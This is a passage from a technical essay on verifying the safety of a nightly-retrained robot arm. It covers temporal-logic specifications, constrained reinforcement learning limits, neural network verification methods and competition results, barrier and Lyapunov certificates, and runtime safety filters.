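| 2.0 m | 1.0 m/s | 1.31 m | 0.69 m |
| 1.5 m | 0.8 m/s | 1.04 m | 0.46 m |
| 1.0 m | 0.8 m/s | 1.04 m | −0.04 m |

The robustness is the lowest margin, −0.04 m, so the run violates the rule, though that doesn't necessarily mean anyone was hurt. If the person was walking straight at the arm at 1.6 m/s, and the arm only began reacting at the third sample, it would have touched them at about 5 cm/s. The margin shows when the arm should already have been braking, so the engineer would next check the log for the brake command.

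The score covers only the recorded samples. If the log has one every 0.01 s and the arm moves at 1 m/s, the gap can shrink by up to 2.6 cm between samples. Combining rules can also mix units. If the engineer adds "and $v \le 1$ m/s", the minimum compares metres with metres per second, and changing the speed unit to mm/s can change which rule determines the score. Dividing each margin by a typical value first avoids this, but someone has to choose those values.

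### Getting formulas from data or from a language model

Writing such formulas takes expertise, so researchers have tried to automate it. Specification mining searches for a formula that fits recorded runs. A simple version fixes a template, such as "always $g \ge S(v) + c$", and finds the largest $c$ for which every run satisfies it. The three samples above give $c = -0.04$ m. The resulting rule permits the violation, because mining fits the formula to what the arm did, whether or not it was safe.

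Mining is more useful for checking assumptions. An engineer could mine the logs for the fastest speed at which anyone approached the arm and compare it with the assumed 1.6 m/s. *From High-Level Communication Requirements to KPIs via Conformal Signal Temporal Logic Learning* (2026) combines mining with conformal prediction, a statistical method that bounds how often new data will break a learned rule. In the simplest case, with 99 comparable shifts on record, the chance that someone in the next shift approaches faster than anyone in those 99 is at most 1 in 100. This bound holds only if the next shift is comparable too, and people may move differently around an arm that has learned to move faster.

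Language models can translate a written requirement into a formula. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (English, Walker and colleagues, 2025) notes that researchers often report that over 90% of their systems' formulas are exactly correct. At 90%, a set of twenty rules would have only a 12% chance of containing no mistakes, if mistakes are independent. The published figures also overstate accuracy in practice, because they typically come from formulas with placeholders, such as "prop1 until prop2". When English and colleagues required systems to link each placeholder to a condition in a concrete world, they found a "severe accuracy decline". For the bench arm, this linking step turns "the person is too close" into a comparison between a particular sensor reading and $S(v)$.

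Numbers are another source of errors. Ye and colleagues built a test set of 28,880 requirements in English and Chinese, 73% of which need some calculation, such as converting 10,000 feet to 3,048 metres. Their system passes these calculations to ordinary programs and leaves the wording to the language model. They score the results by format accuracy, which ignores all thresholds and times, and by formula accuracy, which also requires the numbers to match. Format accuracy would count "stay 0.1 m away" as a correct translation of "stay 1 m away", so a safety engineer should look only at formula accuracy.

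Ye and colleagues also distinguish conditions from events. The rule "If the gap drops below $S(v)$, brake" can mean that the arm brakes whenever the gap is too small, or only at the moment it becomes too small. Under the second reading, an arm switched on while a person is already beside it never brakes.

English and colleagues supply each formula in their data with one run that satisfies it and one that violates it. An engineer can do the same for a drafted rule. The first two samples in the table above should pass "always $g \ge S(v)$", and all three together should fail. Checking this would catch a reversed inequality or a misplaced decimal point, but it won't reveal a missing rule.

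### Constraining the learning process

The braking rule describes how the arm must behave during one run. An arm that retrains every night also needs rules for the learning itself. If $\tau_{k,i}$ is the $i$-th trial in round $k$ and $\varphi$ is the specification, the rule for trials is

$$\tau_{k,i} \models \varphi \quad \text{for every round } k \text{ and every trial } i.$$

The constraint also applies to rejected versions, resets and recovery movements. The rule for accepted policies is stronger because every run that the new policy $\pi_k$ could produce in the model must satisfy $\varphi$, not just the recorded trials.

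The last set of rules lists what the learner may not alter. In Zhou and colleagues' framework, a self-improving robot may change its controller code and even the stage that verifies its updates. For the bench arm, the list should include the formula, the braking code, the values 0.1 s, 2 m/s² and 1.6 m/s, and the network that detects people. If the nightly job retrains that network together with the policy, the measured gap changes meaning even though $S(v)$ looks the same.

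Hartmann and colleagues report that the 2025 standard requires checksums for the configuration of safety functions and protection against unauthorised changes. The nightly job should have no permission to write to the configuration files, and a separate program can compare their checksums before each release. This check would detect a change from 1.6 to 1.2, but not a new policy that holds the arm in front of the camera.

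Kolhar wants teams to settle the meaning of "safe exploration" first, a term that can refer to several conditions on the trials. Under a strict definition, no trial may violate $\varphi$. Other definitions require violations to stay within a budget or to be unlikely. Another allows the robot to try anything from which it can still return to a known safe state. Some teams check only the final policy, which does not establish whether the trials were safe.

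The choice of constraint determines whether a fast approach that stops two centimetres from a hand counts as a violation. An arm moving at 1 m/s needs 35 cm to stop, so if the hand stays still, the arm can wait until the gap is 37 cm to react and still miss it. The braking rule counts this as a violation because the arm should have reacted at 1.31 m. A rule that counts only collisions treats the trial as a success, so the learner may repeat the approach and hit someone who leans forward.

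### How strict the limit should be

Reinforcement learning usually models the robot's world as a Markov decision process, in which the current state and action determine the probability of each next state. A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost $c$ to the reward $r$ and sets a limit $d$ on its average:

$$\text{maximise } \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big] \le d.$$

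If each violation counts as 1, then $d = 0.01$ allows an expected 0.01 violations per episode. A probability limit instead restricts the chance that an episode contains any violation, and a hard limit allows no violations.

| Limit | Condition | What it permits in 10,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | On average at most 0.01 violations per episode | About 100 violations, possibly all in a few episodes |
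| Probability | At most a 1% chance that an episode contains a violation | About 100 episodes with violations, and any number in each |
| Hard | Every run that the model allows satisfies φ | None, as long as the model's assumptions hold |

An expected-cost limit is the easiest to train with, because the learner can treat the cost much like a negative reward. That also makes it unsuitable for preventing serious injuries. Unless the engineer weights the cost by severity, an arm that is 4 cm too close counts the same as one that hits somebody at full speed. Many algorithms also discount later steps, and with a common discount factor of 0.99 per step, a violation at step 200 counts 13% as much as one at the start.

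The constraint's limit also has to match the target failure rate. An arm that makes 1,000 approaches in a 20-hour day makes 50 an hour. If every violation were a dangerous failure, a target of one failure per million hours would allow one violation in 50 million approaches, so a limit of 0.01 per approach would be 500,000 times too loose.

Under a hard limit, the arm has to move slowly even near people who are standing still, because they may lunge at any moment. A hard limit is also impossible to satisfy if the model allows arbitrarily large sensor errors, as a normal distribution does. The usual compromise is to assume a maximum error, prove that the hard limit holds under that assumption, and estimate separately how often actual errors exceed the maximum. For the bench arm, the braking rule should be a hard limit of this kind, while a limit on the average number of dropped cups is good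 enough.

### What a robot cannot learn from trials alone

Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) prove in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* that when a robot is given a formula as its goal and must learn to satisfy it in an unknown environment, no algorithm can guarantee a good result for most formulas. A guarantee here means that after some finite number of interactions, the algorithm will, with high probability, output a policy whose chance of satisfying the formula is close to the best possible. This is possible only for formulas that can always be decided within some fixed number of steps, such as "the brake is on for the next two steps". That excludes requirements that something "always" hold or "eventually" happen, with no time limit.

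Their example shows why. A robot has two actions. One leads to a good state with a small probability $p$ per attempt, and the other leads to a bad state with the same probability. Otherwise nothing happens. The robot doesn't know which action is which. In $N$ attempts, its chance of seeing anything happen is at most $1 - (1-p)^N$. If $p$ is one in a million, 10,000 attempts give it at most about a 1% chance of learning which action is which, and otherwise it has to guess. A robot that must never reach the bad state has the same problem as one that must eventually reach the good state. Allowing more attempts doesn't solve it, because for any number of attempts, $p$ can be so small that the robot will probably see nothing happen.

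Yang and colleagues describe several ways around the result. One is to set a time limit, such as replacing "always" with "throughout this 20-hour shift". That makes a guarantee possible in principle, but at 100 steps per second the shift has 7.2 million steps. Another is to assume more about the environment. If an engineer knows that $p$ is at least one in a million, then by the zero-failure rule about 3 million attempts give a 95% chance of seeing a transition.

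The bench arm allows a better assumption than the two-action example, where neither action is known to be safe. The arm can always brake, and the model gives its stopping distance. The braking rule follows from this, so the arm doesn't have to learn it by trial. It still has to learn how to hand over cups within the rule, where a mistake means losing a cup.

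## Proving a property of a fixed neural controller

Once the nightly job has finished, the weights stay fixed until the next evening, and an engineer can try to prove that this network obeys the braking rule. One way is to bound the network's outputs over a whole range of inputs. Another is to follow the closed loop forward in time and compute a set that contains every state it can reach. A third is to find a certificate, a function whose values show that the robot never leaves the safe states.

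Bounds on the network's output are enough to verify the braking rule. The rule requires braking whenever $g < S(v)$, and $S(v)$ already accounts for the physics of stopping. If the policy takes $g$ and $v$ as inputs, the engineer only has to show that every input with $g < S(v)$ produces a braking command. Proving a requirement about the outcome, such as "the arm is stationary before contact", also takes a model of how the arm and the person move, so the engineer needs reachable sets or a certificate.

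### Bounding the output of a network

Many of the networks that people verify consist of weighted sums and rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU passes on positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero, so $\text{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$. A network with two such neurons is small enough to check by hand:

$$y = \text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x), \qquad -1 \le x \le 1.$$

Suppose $y$ is a commanded speed and the engineer wants to prove that $y \le 1.5$. The network computes $|x|$, so $y$ never exceeds 1 and the claim is true. The difficulty is proving this with a method that also works on networks nobody can simplify by hand.

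Interval bound propagation computes a lower and an upper bound for each neuron, layer by layer. Here $x$ lies between −1 and 1, so $\text{ReLU}(x)$ and $\text{ReLU}(-x)$ each lie between 0 and 1. The method therefore bounds their sum between 0 and 2, and the proof fails. The upper bound is too loose because it adds the highest value of one neuron, at $x = 1$, to the highest value of the other, at $x = -1$, and $x$ cannot have both values at once.

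Linear bound propagation keeps track of how the neurons depend on $x$. It encloses each ReLU between two straight lines. If a neuron's input $z$ ranges from a negative number $l$ to a positive number $u$, the upper line joins the two ends of the curve:

$$\text{ReLU}(z) \le \frac{u(z - l)}{u - l}.$$

With $l = -1$ and $u = 1$, this gives $\text{ReLU}(x) \le (x+1)/2$ and $\text{ReLU}(-x) \le (1-x)/2$. Adding these bounds cancels $x$ and gives $y \le 1$, which proves the claim.

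The lower line can be $\alpha z$ for any slope $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, and the choice affects how tight the bound is. If both neurons have the same slope, the lower lines add up to $y \ge 0$, but if one has slope 1 and the other 0, they give only $y \ge -1$. According to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, the winning verifier, α,β-CROWN, handles this by improving its bounds step by step with gradient ascent, much as training improves a network's weights.

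Some verifiers use zonotopes instead of pairs of lines. *Abstract Interpretation of Fixpoint Iterators with Applications to Neural Networks* (2021) defines a zonotope as a centre plus a weighted sum of error terms, each ranging from −1 to 1. In the example, $\text{ReLU}(x)$ becomes $x/2 + 1/4 + \eta_1/4$ and $\text{ReLU}(-x)$ becomes $-x/2 + 1/4 + \eta_2/4$. Again $x$ cancels, and $y$ lies between 0 and 1.

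All of these bounds can be too loose but never too tight, so a bound below 1.5 proves the property, while a bound of 2 leaves the question open. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) says that such methods "can make stupid mistakes" but work well in practice.

### Splitting what the bounds leave open

Splitting the range at $x = 0$ also proves the claim, even with plain intervals. For $x$ between 0 and 1, $\text{ReLU}(-x)$ is 0 and $\text{ReLU}(x)$ is at most 1, so $y \le 1$. The other half works the same way.

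A branch-and-bound verifier first computes bounds for the whole range and stops if they prove the claim. Otherwise it searches for a counterexample, for instance by following the network's gradient towards higher outputs. If it finds none, it splits the problem and repeats the process on each part.

When a network has only a few inputs, such as $g$ and $v$, the verifier can split their ranges. An image has thousands of inputs, so splitting on a neuron is usually better. The neuron's input is positive in one branch and negative in the other, so the ReLU is linear in each and needs no approximation. A network with $n$ undecided neurons has up to $2^n$ combinations of branches, or about $10^{90}$ for 300 neurons. The search is practical only because good bounds settle most branches before they need further splitting.

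An engineer can also hand the exact network to a general-purpose solver. In a mixed-integer program, each undecided ReLU gets a switch $b$ that is either 0 or 1:

$$y \ge 0, \quad y \ge z, \quad y \le u\,b, \quad y \le z - l(1 - b).$$

These conditions force $y = z$ if $b = 1$ and $y = 0$ if $b = 0$. The engineer adds the violation, here "the output is above 1.5", as another condition and looks for a solution. The two-neuron network has none, because the output is 0 when both switches are 1, which requires $x = 0$, and at most 1 in every other case. According to Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN uses this encoding only for smaller networks, with tight values of $l$ and $u$ from its linear bounds.

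### From Reluplex to the current verifiers

In 2017, Katz, Barrett and colleagues published Reluplex, the verifier that made this problem widely known. It extended the simplex algorithm, a standard method for linear constraints, to handle ReLUs, and it split on a neuron only when necessary. They tested it on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise an aircraft how to turn to avoid another. Each network has five inputs, 300 neurons in six layers, and five outputs, and the lowest output determines the advice. One of the ten properties says that if the other aircraft is far away and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit. The original run times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished.

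ACAS Xu is now an easy benchmark. Ladner and colleagues gave the verifiers 116 seconds for each of 186 combinations of network and property. Three verifiers settled all 186, proving 139 and finding counterexamples to the other 47, and α,β-CROWN often took about two seconds. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry that computes linear bounds but never splits, proved 54 of the 139, so most proofs on these networks needed splitting as well as good bounds.

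In the competition's regular track, α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of 3,373 questions, or 94%. The table shows its results on some of the benchmarks, with the average time limit per question.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Time limit | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyapunov function for a quadrotor | 275 | 6 | about 30 s | 80 of 80 |
| Safety certificates | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | about 1.5 min | 12 of 12 |
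| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 116 s | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 100 s | 123 of 200 |
| Indoor robot camera | 466,000–7.4 million | 5,376 | 3.5 min | 99 of 100 |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 s | 177 of 200 |
| VGGNet-16 classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 20 min | 18 of 18 |

The VGGNet-16 questions in the last row concern small changes to individual images, some of them to a single pixel, so they don't show that verifiers can handle networks with 138 million parameters in general. The ACAS Xu properties are broader and cover whole regions of possible encounters. According to *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (2026), the feasibility of formal verification depends on the size of the state and perturbation sets, as well as the network's architecture and the model of the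 system.

The indoor camera benchmark is the closest of these to robot vision, and it shows how small the sets can be. The verifiers had to prove that a classifier still recognises an object when the camera moves by, for example, a hundredth of a millimetre or rotates by 0.00025 degrees. A camera mounted on the bench arm would probably shake by more than that whenever the arm stopped.

The percentages also depend on the choice of questions. For the vision transformers, the α,β-CROWN team removed images that a basic method could verify easily and images for which an attack found a counterexample. So 123 of 200 is a score on hard cases and doesn't predict how often a verifier would succeed on a new policy.

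Entrants lose 150 points for each wrong answer and gain 10 for each right one. But the organisers usually don't know the right answer, so they detect a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. On the vision transformer benchmark, a tool called ACT reported all 200 proofs. The team had removed nearly all the images with known counterexamples, so that benchmark can hardly expose a false proof. ACT also gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks, so I wouldn't count its 200 proofs as an achievement yet. Vibecheck, which its developers wrote mostly with the language model Claude Opus 4.8, came second overall without a detected error.

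The field is also growing. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports 8 teams and 16 regular benchmarks. A year later, the competition had 11 teams and 24 benchmarks.

### Following the closed loop over time

A network can have the right output for every input and still be part of an unsafe system. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) includes an example from the same family as ACAS Xu. Nine small networks output advice once per second on whether a pilot should climb or descend, and for most advice the pilot can choose among several accelerations. In one scenario, the aircraft starts out descending at 22.5 feet per second. Three tools prove that it stays clear of the other aircraft if the pilot always picks the middle acceleration. With the same networks, there is a near-collision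 if the pilot always picks the worst permitted acceleration.

A closed-loop proof has to include the pilot, or the person at the bench. It computes the reachable set in steps:

1. Choose a set of starting states, such as every gap from 1.9 to 2.0 m combined with every speed from 0.7 to 0.8 m/s.
2. Bound the commands that the network can give anywhere in this set, with the methods above.
3. Apply the equations of motion to every combination of state, command and movement of the person for one control period. Enclose all the resulting states, including those between two commands.
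4. Check that the enclosure contains no unsafe state.
5. Take the states at the end of the period as the new starting set and return to step 2.

The enclosure needs a simple shape, such as a box or a zonotope, to keep the computation manageable. But a simple shape also includes some states that the robot can't reach. The next step starts from those states too, so the errors carry over and can grow.

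Interval bounds can grow quickly even when the arm is converging on its target. Suppose the arm starts within 1 cm of the target and the policy halves the remaining distance at each step. If $x$ is the signed distance from the target, the command is $u = -x/2$ and the next distance is $x + u = x/2$. After ten steps the arm is within 0.001 cm of the target. An interval calculation keeps only the ranges of $x$ (−1 to 1) and $u$ (−0.5 to 0.5), not the relation between them, so it allows a next distance of up to 1.5 cm. After ten steps the interval extends to 58 cm on either side of the target.

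The cause is the same as in the two-neuron network, where intervals lost the connection between the neurons. Here they lose the connection between the state and the command, so the analysis can't account for the policy correcting errors. Linear bounds preserve this connection. If they enclose the command between $-x/2 - 0.01$ and $-x/2 + 0.01$, each step halves the set and adds 0.01 cm on each side, so the set settles to within about 0.02 cm of zero.

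In a real network, the added error grows because a wider set leaves more neurons undecided, which loosens the bounds and widens the set further. The tools in the competition use more flexible shapes to limit this growth. JuliaReach and CROWN-Reach describe the robot's motion with Taylor models, which are polynomials plus an interval for the remaining error. CROWN-Reach, made partly by the α,β-CROWN team, combines Taylor models with linear bounds on the network to preserve the relation between state and command from step to step.

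Sasaki and colleagues ran four tools on 12 benchmarks. These results show the range:

| Task | State variables | Network | Time covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance from a braking car | 6 | 5 layers of 20 neurons | 5 s | Four tools prove it, in 0.1 to 3.2 s |
| Steer around an obstacle, robustly trained | 4 | 2 layers of 64 | 6 s | Four tools prove it, in 2 to 33 s |
| Steer around an obstacle, ordinary training | 4 | 2 layers of 64 | 6 s | Two tools prove it, in 135 and 412 s |
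| Bring a quadrotor to a set height | 12 | 3 layers of 64 | 5 s | Two tools prove it, in 33 s and 58 min |
| Dock a spacecraft within a speed limit | 4 | 2 layers of 256 | 40 s | No tool proves it |

The car's problem is nearly the same as the bench arm's. It must keep a gap that grows with its own speed while the car in front slows down, and the tools can determine almost instantly whether it does. This is encouraging, but the starting set is narrow, with each car's speed known to within 0.2.

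Wider starting sets are much harder to verify. For the quadrotor, six of the starting values can vary by 0.4 in either direction. CROWN-Reach had to divide this set into 1,024 parts and prove the property for each one separately. JuliaReach succeeded only after its developers shrank each of the six ranges by a factor of 100. A proof for such a small set is correct but not much use, since a gust of wind could push the quadrotor out of it.

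Even small systems can be hard to verify. The spacecraft has only four state variables, and its controller behaves well in simulation, but the reachable set computed by CORA, another of the tools, "explodes over time". Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to the speed limit, which depends nonlinearly on distance. In another benchmark, where a cart balances a pole, they suspect the control frequency. The network acts every 0.02 seconds, so ten seconds includes 500 steps that could each add error. CORA could prove that the cart settles, but only for a starting set with each side cut to 40% of its original length.

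The two steering controllers have the same architecture, but CORA verified the robustly trained one about 180 times faster. Its developers had updated the weights using whole sets of states instead of single points. For a robot that retrains every night, this may be the most useful result in the report, because it suggests that a company can choose a training method that makes a new proof practical each morning. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* describes theoretical results showing that neural networks can approximate functions in a form that even interval bounds can verify, though the construction is probably exponential in the size of the input domain.

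The controller timing assumed in the proof also has to match the real robot. Most tools assume that the network issues a command at fixed moments and holds it until the next one, but immrax assumes that the network reacts continuously. For one controller, three tools prove that a pendulum reaches its permitted range in time, whereas immrax finds a starting point in the continuous version from which the pendulum arrives too late.

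Progress on these benchmarks has slowed. In 2024, the *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report* described better results than the year before and speed-ups of up to ten times. In 2026, the tools proved essentially the same cases as in 2025, though JuliaReach became several times faster on some. Outside these benchmarks, *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) reports reachability analysis of larger systems, with up to 72 state variables, for manipulation and quadrotor tasks, including hardware tests. Its method also allows a neural network to model the robot's motion. The proof then applies only to the learned model, so the engineer still has to show how far the real robot can deviate from it.

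The proofs in the table cover at most 40 seconds. The bench arm works for 20 hours, or 72,000 seconds, which is too long to compute a useful reachable set. The engineer can prove single approaches of a few seconds each, provided that every approach starts inside the proven set. A proof for unlimited time needs an invariant set, which the closed loop never leaves once it is inside.

### Certificates for unlimited time

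A barrier function describes an invariant set with a single number. Let $x$ be the state and $x'$ any state that can follow it when the policy is in control, whatever the person does. A function $B$ proves safety if

$$
\begin{aligned}
B(x) &\ge 0 && \text{for every starting state},\\
B(x) &< 0 && \text{for every unsafe state},\\
B(x') &\ge 0 && \text{whenever } B(x) \ge 0.
\end{aligned}
$$

The robot starts with $B \ge 0$, each step preserves this, and no unsafe state satisfies it. The robot is therefore safe after any number of steps, and the engineer only has to analyze a single step. In continuous time, the condition on each step is replaced by the condition that $B$ must not decrease when it is zero.

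The bench arm's stopping distance provides such a function. Without the reaction time, $S(v)$ reduces to $0.8v$ for the person's walking plus $v^2/4$ for the arm's braking. Let

$$B(g, v) = g - 0.8v - \frac{v^2}{4}.$$

A state is unsafe if the gap is zero while the arm is moving, and $B$ is negative in every such state. While the arm brakes at 2 m/s², the stopping distance shrinks at $v + 1.6$ metres per second. The gap can't shrink faster, so $B$ doesn't fall. Once the arm is stationary, $B$ equals the gap, which can't be negative even if the person walks up to the arm.

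The remaining step is to prove that the policy commands full braking whenever $B = 0$. This property depends only on the network, and the methods for bounding outputs can check it. In practice the engineer would want some margin, since a learned network may output 1.9 where the proof requires exactly 2. Basing $B$ on braking at 1.5 m/s² provides that margin, because any braking command from 1.5 to 2 then satisfies the condition. However, an arm moving at 1 m/s then has to start braking at 1.40 m instead of 1.05 m.

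A Lyapunov function proves stability, which means that the robot settles at a target state $x^*$. Its conditions are

$$V(x^*) = 0, \qquad V(x) > 0 \ \text{ and } \ V(x') < V(x) \ \text{ for every other } x \text{ in the region}.$$

For the arm that halves its distance to the target, $V = x^2$ works because each step divides it by four. This argument replaces the ten-step reachability calculation and also covers all later steps. If a set of the form $V \le c$ lies within the region, a robot that starts in the set can't leave it. A stable arm can still be unsafe, because it may pass through the space occupied by somebody's head before settling at the handover position. To rule that out, all the unsafe states have to lie outside the set $V \le c$.

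Finding the function is the hard part. For the bench arm, it can be derived in a page of mechanics, but for most robots nobody knows a suitable formula. Researchers therefore use a learner, which trains a candidate function, often a small neural network, on sampled states. A verifier then searches the whole region for a state where the candidate violates a condition. If it finds one, the learner adds that state to its training data and retrains the candidate. If the verifier proves that there is none, the candidate is a certificate.

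Suppose the learner proposes $B = g - 0.8v$ for the arm, which leaves out the arm's own braking distance. The verifier might return the state $g = 0.8$ m and $v = 1$ m/s, where $B$ is zero. If a person is walking towards the arm while it brakes fully, the gap shrinks at 2.6 m/s but $0.8v$ shrinks at only 1.6 m/s, so $B$ becomes negative. The arm would hit the person after 0.36 seconds, still moving at 0.29 m/s. This example shows the learner that its function overestimates safety at high speed. The exchange isn't guaranteed to end, and if it doesn't, the engineer can't tell whether the policy is unsafe or the learner has just failed to find a certificate.

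The verification competition includes two benchmarks of this kind. One, cersyve, supplies safety certificates for control tasks with two to six state variables. Each network combines a certificate with the policy and the equations of motion, and has 1,000 to 4,000 parameters in total. Each task has one certificate from after initial training and another from after fine-tuning. Ladner and colleagues report six proofs and six counterexamples among the 12 networks, which is consistent with fine-tuning having repaired every faulty certificate. SuperSimple found all six counterexamples but none of the proofs, which would fit with falsification being easier than verification.

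The other benchmark concerns a controller and a Lyapunov function for a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane, with six inputs. Vibecheck and α,β-CROWN settled all 80 questions, with 68 proofs and 12 counterexamples, and no other tool produced a proof. The benchmark's designers replaced the quadrotor's equations of motion with a small ReLU network trained to approximate them. This makes verification easier, but the 68 proofs apply only to the network's approximation of those equations.

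These networks are so small because the conditions must hold throughout the state space. A grid with 100 values per variable has 10,000 cells for the arm's gap and speed, but a trillion for six variables. Branch and bound avoids checking most of these cells, but the work still grows exponentially with the number of variables. A certificate also applies to only one policy, so the engineer has to check the conditions again after retraining.

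### The gap to the policies now in use

OpenVLA, an open vision-language-action model released in 2024, has 7 billion parameters, about 50 times as many as VGGNet-16 and about 90,000 times as many as the larger of the two vision transformers in the competition. The controllers in the closed-loop competition have at most a thousand neurons, five hidden layers and 12 inputs, which is fewer inputs than a single row of pixels in a small camera image would require.

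The vision transformers indicate how well verifiers can handle the architecture behind these policies. Their designers reduced them to two or three layers and replaced one standard component with another that is easier to verify. The property to be proved is that the network assigns an image to the same one of ten classes when every pixel changes by at most 1/255 of its range. The two networks classify only about 60% of unaltered images correctly. A proof about them therefore guarantees that a small disturbance won't alter the answer, even if the answer is wrong, and it doesn't cover a robot's movements.

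Diffusion policies are also difficult to verify because they start with random numbers and run a network on them repeatedly until the numbers form a movement. For a verifier, the random numbers are additional inputs that can take many values. Approximation errors also carry over from each run to the next, so they can build up within a single action, just as they do over time in the closed loop.

Recent work on robots mostly proves narrower properties of smaller networks. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) trains a navigation policy and then bounds its outputs when the sensor readings are off by a limited amount. It uses small networks because verification takes more computation as networks grow. The result shows that small sensor errors cannot cause large changes in the robot's commands, but showing that the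 robot avoids obstacles would take a closed-loop proof.

A few numbers can sometimes replace camera images as the input. For an aircraft that steers along a taxiway by camera, researchers put an image generator in front of the controller. The generator takes the aircraft's position and heading, plus two numbers for changes in the surroundings, and produces the image the camera would see. The combined network has four inputs instead of thousands, and nine of the competition's verifiers settled all 60 questions about it. Another benchmark uses the same idea to check whether a network correctly estimates the distance to a vehicle. Its networks have five inputs and up to 68 million parameters, and the best verifiers settled 20 of its 21 questions.

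For the bench arm, this method could bound the error of the network that measures $g$. The engineer would train a generator to draw a person at a given distance, then prove that the measured gap is never off by more than, say, 15 cm. The proof would cover every image the generator can draw within the chosen ranges, but it wouldn't cover a dark sleeve against a dark bench if the generator can't draw one.

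## Restricting the robot's actions while it learns

When the nightly job changes the weights of the bench arm's network, a proof about the network no longer applies, but a proof about a safety filter still does. The filter sits between the policy and the motors and treats a command the same way whichever version of the policy produced it. Zhou and colleagues include such a filter in their model of a self-improving robot, and every proposed action passes through it before having any physical effect.

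The engineer has to prove that the filter keeps the robot inside a safe set $C$. Let $F(x,a)$ be the action that the filter passes on when the robot is in state $x$ and the policy proposes $a$. Let $f(x,u,w)$ be the next state if the robot executes $u$ while the person makes the movement $w$. The requirement is

$$f\big(x, F(x,a), w\big) \in C \quad \text{for every } x \in C,\ \text{every } a \text{ and every } w \text{ that the model allows}.$$

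The weights $\theta$ don't appear in the theorem, so it covers tonight's version of the policy, versions the company will later reject, and even a policy that outputs random numbers. It also covers the trials during learning.

"Every $a$" includes a command that arrives late, never arrives or isn't a number, so the filter needs a default response such as braking. The policy must also have no influence on the filter except through $a$. If both run on one computer, an update that slows the network could delay the filter's check beyond the 0.1 s that the proof assumes.

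### The filter on the bench arm

Suppose the person is 1.0 m away, the arm is moving at 0.5 m/s, and the new policy commands 0.9 m/s. At that speed the arm would need 1.17 m to stop, which is more than the gap. The filter solves $S(v) = 1.0$ for the highest speed it can allow, using the speed limit that follows from the braking rule:

$$v_{\max}(1.0) = \sqrt{4 \cdot 1.0 + 2.6} - 1.8 \approx 0.77 \text{ m/s}.$$

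The filter reduces the 0.9 m/s command to 0.77 m/s, but would have passed a command of 0.6 m/s unchanged. If the arm is already moving faster than the limit, a lower speed command isn't enough, so the filter commands full braking. The exact limit is 0.769 m/s, and at 0.77 the stopping distance is a millimetre longer than the gap, so the software should round down.

The result depends on four assumptions besides the straight-line geometry. The table shows how the limit at a measured gap of 1.0 m changes when the engineer makes each one more cautious.

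| Assumption | Limit |
|---|---|
| As above: exact gap, person at 1.6 m/s, reaction in 0.1 s, braking at 2 m/s² | 0.77 m/s |
| The sensor may overestimate the gap by 15 cm | 0.65 m/s |
| The person may move at 2.0 m/s | 0.64 m/s |
| The arm reacts in 0.2 s | 0.59 m/s |
| The arm brakes at 1.5 m/s² | 0.61 m/s |
| All four changes together | 0.28 m/s |

Each change lowers the speed limit by 0.1 to 0.2 m/s, but together they cut it by nearly two thirds. An engineer who adds a safety margin to every number can easily end up with an arm that hardly moves.

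### Five kinds of filter

A logical shield works with a finite list of states and actions. Suppose the arm has only three speeds, 0, 0.3 and 0.7 m/s, with stopping distances of 0.16, 0.45 and 0.91 m. The shield allows only a stop when the clearance is below 0.46 m, also allows 0.3 m/s from 0.46 m, and allows all three speeds from 0.92 m. It would reduce the command of 0.9 m/s to 0.7 m/s.

For larger systems, a program computes the permitted actions by working backwards from the unsafe states. It marks those states, then marks any state where every available action could lead to a marked state, depending on what the person does. It repeats this until there are no more states to mark. In the unmarked states, the shield permits the actions that avoid marked states whatever the person does.

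Shields can also enforce rules that depend on what happened earlier. Manganaris and colleagues describe the usual tool, an automaton that updates its internal state at each step according to which facts are true. For the rule that the arm must stay still after an emergency stop until somebody resets it, the automaton needs two states, "normal" and "stopped". The shield then permits actions based on both the automaton's state and the arm's.

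A control barrier function handles continuous commands. The barrier functions used to verify a fixed controller show that one particular policy stays safe. A control barrier function $B$ only requires that some safe action exists in every state where $B \ge 0$. An action $u$ counts as safe if

$$\dot B(x,u) \ge -\alpha B(x),$$

where $\dot B$ is the rate at which $B$ changes and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. Far from danger, $B$ may fall quickly. As it approaches zero, it has to fall more slowly, and at zero it may not fall at all. At each control step the filter solves a small optimisation problem to find the safe action closest to the proposal $u_\pi$:

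$$\min_u\ \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert u - u_\pi \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot B(x,u) \ge -\alpha B(x).$$

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) use the same form for safety constraints in general. They assume that the safe actions form a convex set, one without dents or gaps, so there is only one closest safe action.

For the bench arm, the earlier function $B = g - 0.8v - v^2/4$ works if the reaction time is negligible. With the person walking towards the arm, the condition becomes a limit on the arm's acceleration $a$:

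$$a \le \frac{\alpha B}{0.8 + v/2} - 2.$$

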